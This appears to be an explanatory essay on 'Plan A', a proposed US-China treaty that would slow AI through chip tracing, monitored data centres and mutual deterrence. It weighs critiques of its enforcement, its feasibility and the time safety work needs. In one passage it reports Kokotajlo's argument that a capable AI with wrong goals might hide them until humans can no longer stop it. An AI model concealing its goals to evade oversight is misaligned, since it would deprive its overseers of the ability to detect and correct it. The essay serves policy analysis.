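*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how each country could check on the other without trusting it. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They would also trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records could help find the rest. Plan A estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Nearly all chips would then go into licensed data centres, where each side could install monitoring devices and send auditors. The technology would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion, and thinks it would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

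A government could still use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips for a secret project. In a reply to a reader of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the forecasters put the chance that such a project would reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. They thought political failure was much more likely, with about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken in that time.

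The scenario's 2029 agreement would come too late to prevent the Superhuman AI Researcher that the AI Futures Project now expects in 2027. If monitoring devices take two years to build, work on them would have to begin almost immediately.

### What happens if the agreement fails

Tom Davidson of Forethought broadly supports a slowdown, but warns in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that Plan A could make a later intelligence explosion much faster. The plan holds back software progress while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. One reader replied that this ignores work that has to happen in sequence,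 since extra chips won't deliver the results of a week-long experiment on the first day.

Plan A would enforce an agreement between the United States and China through "mutually assured compute destruction". If either country broke the agreement, the other would destroy the violator's data centres. To make this possible, the United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission.

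Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter a country from enforcing the agreement, because its own data centres would be attacked in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would wreck most of the physical economy. While the enforcing country's leaders hesitated for a few days, the country that cheated could copy its models elsewhere.

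Davidson leans towards limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, although this could produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Better algorithms would also be easier for secret projects to steal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to publishing algorithms at all, since someone might find one that needs very few chips. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible.

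Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose going further, with a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances and restrict research and large training runs, while letting people keep today's safe applications. If the agreement collapsed, the result would be less explosive because the world would have less computing power. However, the AI Futures Project thinks countries would be less likely to keep to an agreement that offers them so little progress.

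### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. He still considers the alternatives worse.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and have devices to monitor compliance, yet still find no terms they both accept. Plan A appeals to China because it gives Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If an agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to contain China.

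So far the US and China have agreed on much less. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Presidents Trump and Xi set up talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The agreement could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not limit what anyone may train.

### How much time safety needs

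Amodei thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from powerful AI, believes companies can build it safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations would follow. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research, but no faster than it needed to stay ahead.

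Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the US slowed down alone, it could use up the whole lead, but with stricter export controls on chips, he might get most of the time he wants without China's cooperation. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years, far longer than any likely lead, so getting that much time would take an international agreement.

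Nobody has good evidence on how many years safety work needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until people could no longer stop it, so developers can't simply test for failures and fix them as they go. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade. His argument is a good reason to expect slow progress on safety, but it does not show whether the work will take three years or thirty.

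The two sides are closer on the next practical step. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that domestic regulation may have to come before an international agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, Amodei's domestic measures would reduce the American lead by less than the length of the delay suggests.

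### If the danger is not close

Other critics think that neither plan is necessary. Scientific American reported that researchers were suspicious of an earlier call by Anthropic for a slowdown, which came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic's commercial motives are a reason to check its claims, but METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed is not based only on what the company says. That acceleration may still not lead to superintelligence soon, and Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who thinks it won't should oppose Plan A.

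If the critics are right that AI contributes little to research, a waiting period would slow research only slightly. By the same calculation as for the training delay, a 90-day wait sets research back by about four days if the new model makes it 5 per cent faster, but by 45 days if the model doubles its speed. Plan A, by contrast, would require governments to inspect data centres, control the chip supply and ban some algorithms for a decade, even if the explosion it was meant to prevent was never going to happen.
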